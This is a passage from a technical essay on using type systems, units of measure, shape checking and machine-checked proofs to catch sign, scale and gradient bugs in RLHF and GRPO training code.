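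The curvature rule would also have rejected the loss that Ziegler and colleagues printed without its minus sign. Without the sign, the loss is the log-probability of the chosen response, which is concave in the reward model's scores and so can be maximised but not minimised.

However, CVXPY can check only the formula, not the training code. A language model's objective is neither convex nor concave in the network's weights, so an engineer would have to write the formula separately in terms of probabilities, and the training code could still differ from it.

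### The unit of β

Types can also carry units of measure, which catch the mistake of adding incompatible quantities. Andrew Kennedy developed the theory in the 1990s, and Microsoft's language F# implements it. Multiplying two quantities multiplies their units, while adding or subtracting them requires the units to match. *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* (2026) describes how a compiler turns each addition into an equation between units and solves all the equations together. If they have no solution, the program does not compile.

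The same reasoning gives the unit of β. The objective subtracts β × KL from a reward, so β × KL must have the unit of reward. Since KL is measured in nats, β must be in reward per nat. In F#, this looks as follows:

```
[<Measure>] type reward
[<Measure>] type nat

let penalised (score: float<reward>) (beta: float<reward/nat>)
              (kl: float<nat>) = score - beta * kl
```

If an engineer forgets β and writes `score - kl`, the compiler reports an error. But it accepts `score + beta * kl`, because units don't encode sign, and it also accepts a β of 0.5 where the designers wanted 0.05.

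The unit of β depends on the algorithm. GRPO divides the centred rewards by their standard deviation, which is also in units of reward, so its advantages have no unit. The penalty in GRPO's loss must also have no unit, so β is in 1/nat. Without the division, β is in reward per nat. A compiler that tracked these units would report an error if a β declared with one unit were passed to code that expects the other, even if both values were 0.1.

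Units can also make some of the earlier scaling tests for loss code unnecessary. Kennedy proved that, roughly speaking, a well-typed function gives consistent results whatever the size of the units. If `penalised` contains no constants with units, multiplying the score and β by 10 must multiply the result by 10, so no test is needed. A reward limit written as a plain `5.0` would break this relation, but F# rejects it. According to *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024), a nonzero number without an annotation counts as unitless. The engineer has to write `5.0<reward>` instead, and the annotation at least shows that the constant must change whenever the reward scale changes.

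F#'s unit types don't catch a wrong conversion factor. Some code computes logarithms to base 2, which gives KL in bits, and 10 nats are about 14.4 bits. F# rejects bits where a function expects nats, so the engineer multiplies by 0.693 nats per bit. If the engineer types 1.443 instead, the units still match, but the penalty is about twice as strong as it should be. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) points out that Kennedy's theory has no conversion operator and proposes a calculus that includes one.

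### Shapes

Training code works mostly on arrays, and PyTorch will often combine two arrays of different shapes by repeating their values (broadcasting). Suppose two responses have advantages of 0.2 and −0.2, stored as a list of two numbers, and their log-probabilities a and b are stored as a column with two rows. Multiplying them gives four products, 0.2a, −0.2a, 0.2b and −0.2b, instead of two. Their average is zero whatever a and b are, so the policy learns nothing, but the program does not crash.

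The Python library jaxtyping lets a programmer write the expected shapes into a function's signature:

```
def policy_loss(logp: Float[Tensor, "responses"],
                adv:  Float[Tensor, "responses"]) -> Float[Tensor, ""]:
    return -(adv * logp).mean()
```

A column has two axes but the annotation allows only one, so the call fails a check at run time. *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types* (2026) objects to run-time checks because a trivial mismatch may surface only after hours of computation.

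*Tensor Shapes* describes an experimental feature of Pyrefly, a Python type checker, that finds shape errors before the program runs. The feature treats dimensions as symbols, so it can catch mistakes that sizes alone do not reveal. If a batch has 8 prompts with 8 responses each, a table with its rows and columns swapped is still 8 by 8 and passes a run-time check of its size. In code written for any number of prompts P and responses R, Pyrefly would infer R by P where the function requires P by R.

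Correct shapes do not guarantee a correct calculation. GRPO should subtract each prompt's mean reward from the rewards for that prompt. If each row holds the rewards for one prompt, `rewards - rewards.mean(dim=0)` instead subtracts the mean of each column, which mixes different prompts. The result still has P rows and R columns, so both tools accept it. Testing the shift relation by adding a constant to the rewards for one prompt would catch this error.

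### Machine-checked proofs about gradients

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a type can express a theorem, and a program with that type is a proof of it. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes Certigrad, a small training system built in Lean with a proof that its gradients are correct.

They illustrate the method with the function log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ), leaving out a minus sign in the exponent. A test at x = 0 passes, because the wrong formula and the right one both give 0.5. In Lean, the programmer must prove that they agree for every x. After applying the rules of calculus, Lean displays what remains to be proved:

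1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This is true only when x is 0, so the proof cannot be completed. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written.

Certigrad's main theorem concerns programs that include random sampling. For a model with parameters θ, it says that

E[ computed gradient ] = ∇ E[ loss ]

where both averages are over the random samples. The enumeration test for KL penalties checks an equation of the same form on small random examples, whereas Certigrad's proof covers every model that meets its conditions. The right-hand side includes the effect of the parameters on what the program samples, which is the part that common implementations of the KL penalty leave out. Certigrad samples from continuous distributions such as the Gaussian, though, so a language model would need new components with their own proofs.

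The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The mathematical rules that Selsam and colleagues assumed instead of proving are true. One false rule, such as x/x = 1 without excluding zero, would make it possible to prove anything.
- Numbers are exact. The real program rounds them.
- Eigen, the library that does the matrix arithmetic, computes the same functions as the versions in the proof.
- The model meets conditions such as differentiability. A separate program proved this for the one model they trained.

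The theorem also doesn't cover whether the loss is the intended one. If someone defines the loss with the reward's sign flipped, Certigrad still provably computes the correct gradient of that loss.

Later work removes some of these assumptions. *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (Shahin, 2026) presents a tool that differentiates a function and returns a proof that the result is correct under stated conditions. The tool uses rules already proved in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, instead of assuming them. It handled all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds, but it works only for functions of one variable.

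*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) covers much more of modern machine learning. Its Lean framework puts array shapes into types, makes every broadcast explicit, and defines reinforcement learning quantities such as returns and advantages. The main theorem about gradients is that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing them, gives the exact derivative of a network built from supported operations. Unsupported parts include complete GPT-style models, GPU code, random number generation and `detach`, which makes PyTorch treat a value as a constant.

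This theorem is weaker than Certigrad's in one respect, because it does not cover the average over random samples. So it would not expose the wrong gradient that comes from using K3 in the loss, and a finite-difference check misses that error for the same reason.

### A typed RLHF objective

The simpler ideas don't require a proof assistant. The Python sketch below defines separate types for rewards, costs, per-token KL, whole-response KL and answers without reasoning. It omits the function bodies, the baseline and the log-probabilities.

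```
class Reward:                           # more is better
    def minus(self, c: Cost) -> Reward: ...
    def as_loss(self) -> Cost: ...      # changes the sign
class RewardPerNat:                     # the type of beta
    def times(self, kl: Nats) -> Cost: ...
```

def strip_reasoning(t: Transcript) -> Answer: ...
def grade(p: Prompt, a: Answer) -> Reward: ...
def total(kl: list[NatsPerToken]) -> Nats: ...
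def minimise(loss: Cost) -> None: ...

score   = grade(prompt, strip_reasoning(transcript))
penalty = beta.times(total(token_kl))
minimise(score.minus(penalty).as_loss())
```

Each type rejects some mistakes and accepts others:

| Type | A mistake it rejects | A mistake it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| `Reward` and `Cost` | `minimise(score)`, which forgets to change the sign | `grade` returns `Reward(-s)` instead of `Reward(s)` |
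| `RewardPerNat` | using a β declared in 1/nat for GRPO | β is 0.5 instead of 0.05 |
| `NatsPerToken` and `Nats` | multiplying β by the average KL per token | `total` includes padding tokens |
| `Answer` | `grade(prompt, transcript)` | `strip_reasoning` leaves some reasoning in |

Distinguishing KL per token from KL per response matters because the two can differ by a factor of hundreds. The standard objective, as given in *PR2* (2026), multiplies β by the KL summed over all tokens. If a response has 500 tokens with an average KL of 0.02 nats, the sum is 10 nats, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 1. Using the average instead reduces the penalty to a negligible 0.002.

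The type checker misses a stray minus sign inside `grade` because it compares only labels, and the result is labelled `Reward` whatever its value. It would also miss a broken `negate` function, like the one suggested as an explanation for the GPT-2 bug, if `as_loss` used it. But the types do confine sign changes to a few short functions, so an anchored test, which checks that a better response becomes more likely, has much less code to cover.

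The `Answer` type partially checks non-interference. If `grade` uses only its two arguments and `strip_reasoning` removes all the reasoning, changing the reasoning cannot change the reward. If all of Anthropic's environments had used such an interface, any environment that passed the whole transcript to its grader would have failed the type check before training. But a grader could still read the transcript from a log file, or by following a link to it that an `Answer` object keeps for debugging. Searching the grader's inputs for a planted random string would detect the transcript in the log file if the search covers the files that the grader reads.

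### Where Python loses the guarantee

Python ignores type annotations at runtime, and annotations and type checkers are both optional. A value of type `Any` is compatible with every other type, so one function without annotations can let a `Cost` through as a `Reward`. A team that uses a checker may still miss some errors. Pyrefly, for example, does not show shape errors by default.

PyTorch adds to the problem by giving every array the same type, `Tensor`, whatever the numbers mean. `NewType`, Python's lightest way to create a new type, does not help much, because `Reward` and `Cost` types created from `Tensor` inherit its arithmetic. The checker therefore accepts `reward + cost` and gives the result the type `Tensor`. To prevent this, an engineer has to write a class that contains the tensor and allows only selected operations, as in the sketch.

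Such a class must provide access to the plain tensor because PyTorch's functions don't distinguish rewards from costs. After `x = cost.value`, the checker treats `x` like any other tensor, so `Reward(x)` can turn a cost into a reward without a type error. The checker also can't verify units where numbers enter the program. If a configuration file contains `beta: 0.1`, the line that wraps it as `RewardPerNat(0.1)` asserts the unit without checking it. F# is stricter, because a plain number does not match one with a unit, but it also lets programmers remove a unit and attach another. Reviewers can search for every such conversion and read those lines closely.

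Run-time checks recover part of what is lost. `minimise` can raise an error if its argument is not a `Cost`, which stops untyped code from passing it a bare tensor. As unxt's *Type Checking* describes, the library combines units with jaxtyping's shapes, so a function can require, for example, an array of N lengths and return an array of N speeds. These checks cover only code that runs, so a short test with default settings would not reach a fault in the offloading code. They may also be incomplete. Of the two most popular checkers that jaxtyping works with, typeguard checks every argument in full, while beartype checks random pieces and could miss one wrong element in a long list. In the machine learning library JAX, shape checks can add almost no overhead, because jaxtyping performs them while JAX prepares the function for compilation, and they are not part of the compiled code.

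### What types, tests and proofs cost

Adding types to existing code is mostly mechanical. Pyrefly's *Tensor Shapes in the Type System* explains that programmers annotate function boundaries and the checker infers the shapes in between. An AI agent converted a range of open-source models, usually in one or two attempts. Wrapping rewards and costs in their own types takes more care, because someone must decide which operations make sense and every programmer then has to use the wrappers. Checking the types doesn't require a GPU or a training run.

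A property-based test takes only a few lines, needs no change to the code under test, and can check actual values. The two-response training run catches a halved β, which none of the types in the sketch can catch. The effort comes later, in choosing generators, setting tolerances and running the test under many combinations of settings.

Proofs take the most work. Selsam and colleagues say their method substantially increased the workload, although they found development less mentally taxing. Their proof exposed two errors in a short piece of optimised code. They also had to write their mathematical libraries from scratch, which Mathlib now makes largely unnecessary, but *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) warns that Lean proofs still require care over details that look trivial to a person.

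A proof need not slow the program down much. On two CPU cores, Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the data than TensorFlow, a standard framework. The program runs much more slowly if the proof also has to cover rounding. For one stage of a search for a neural controller, George and colleagues report about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with its exact model of 32-bit arithmetic. TorchLean can run much faster on GPUs, but its proofs do not cover the GPU code.

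Given the work each requires, types are most useful at an interface that many people write code for, such as the one between hundreds of environments and their graders. A proof makes more sense for a short formula that rarely changes and that many projects copy, such as the gradient of the KL penalty.
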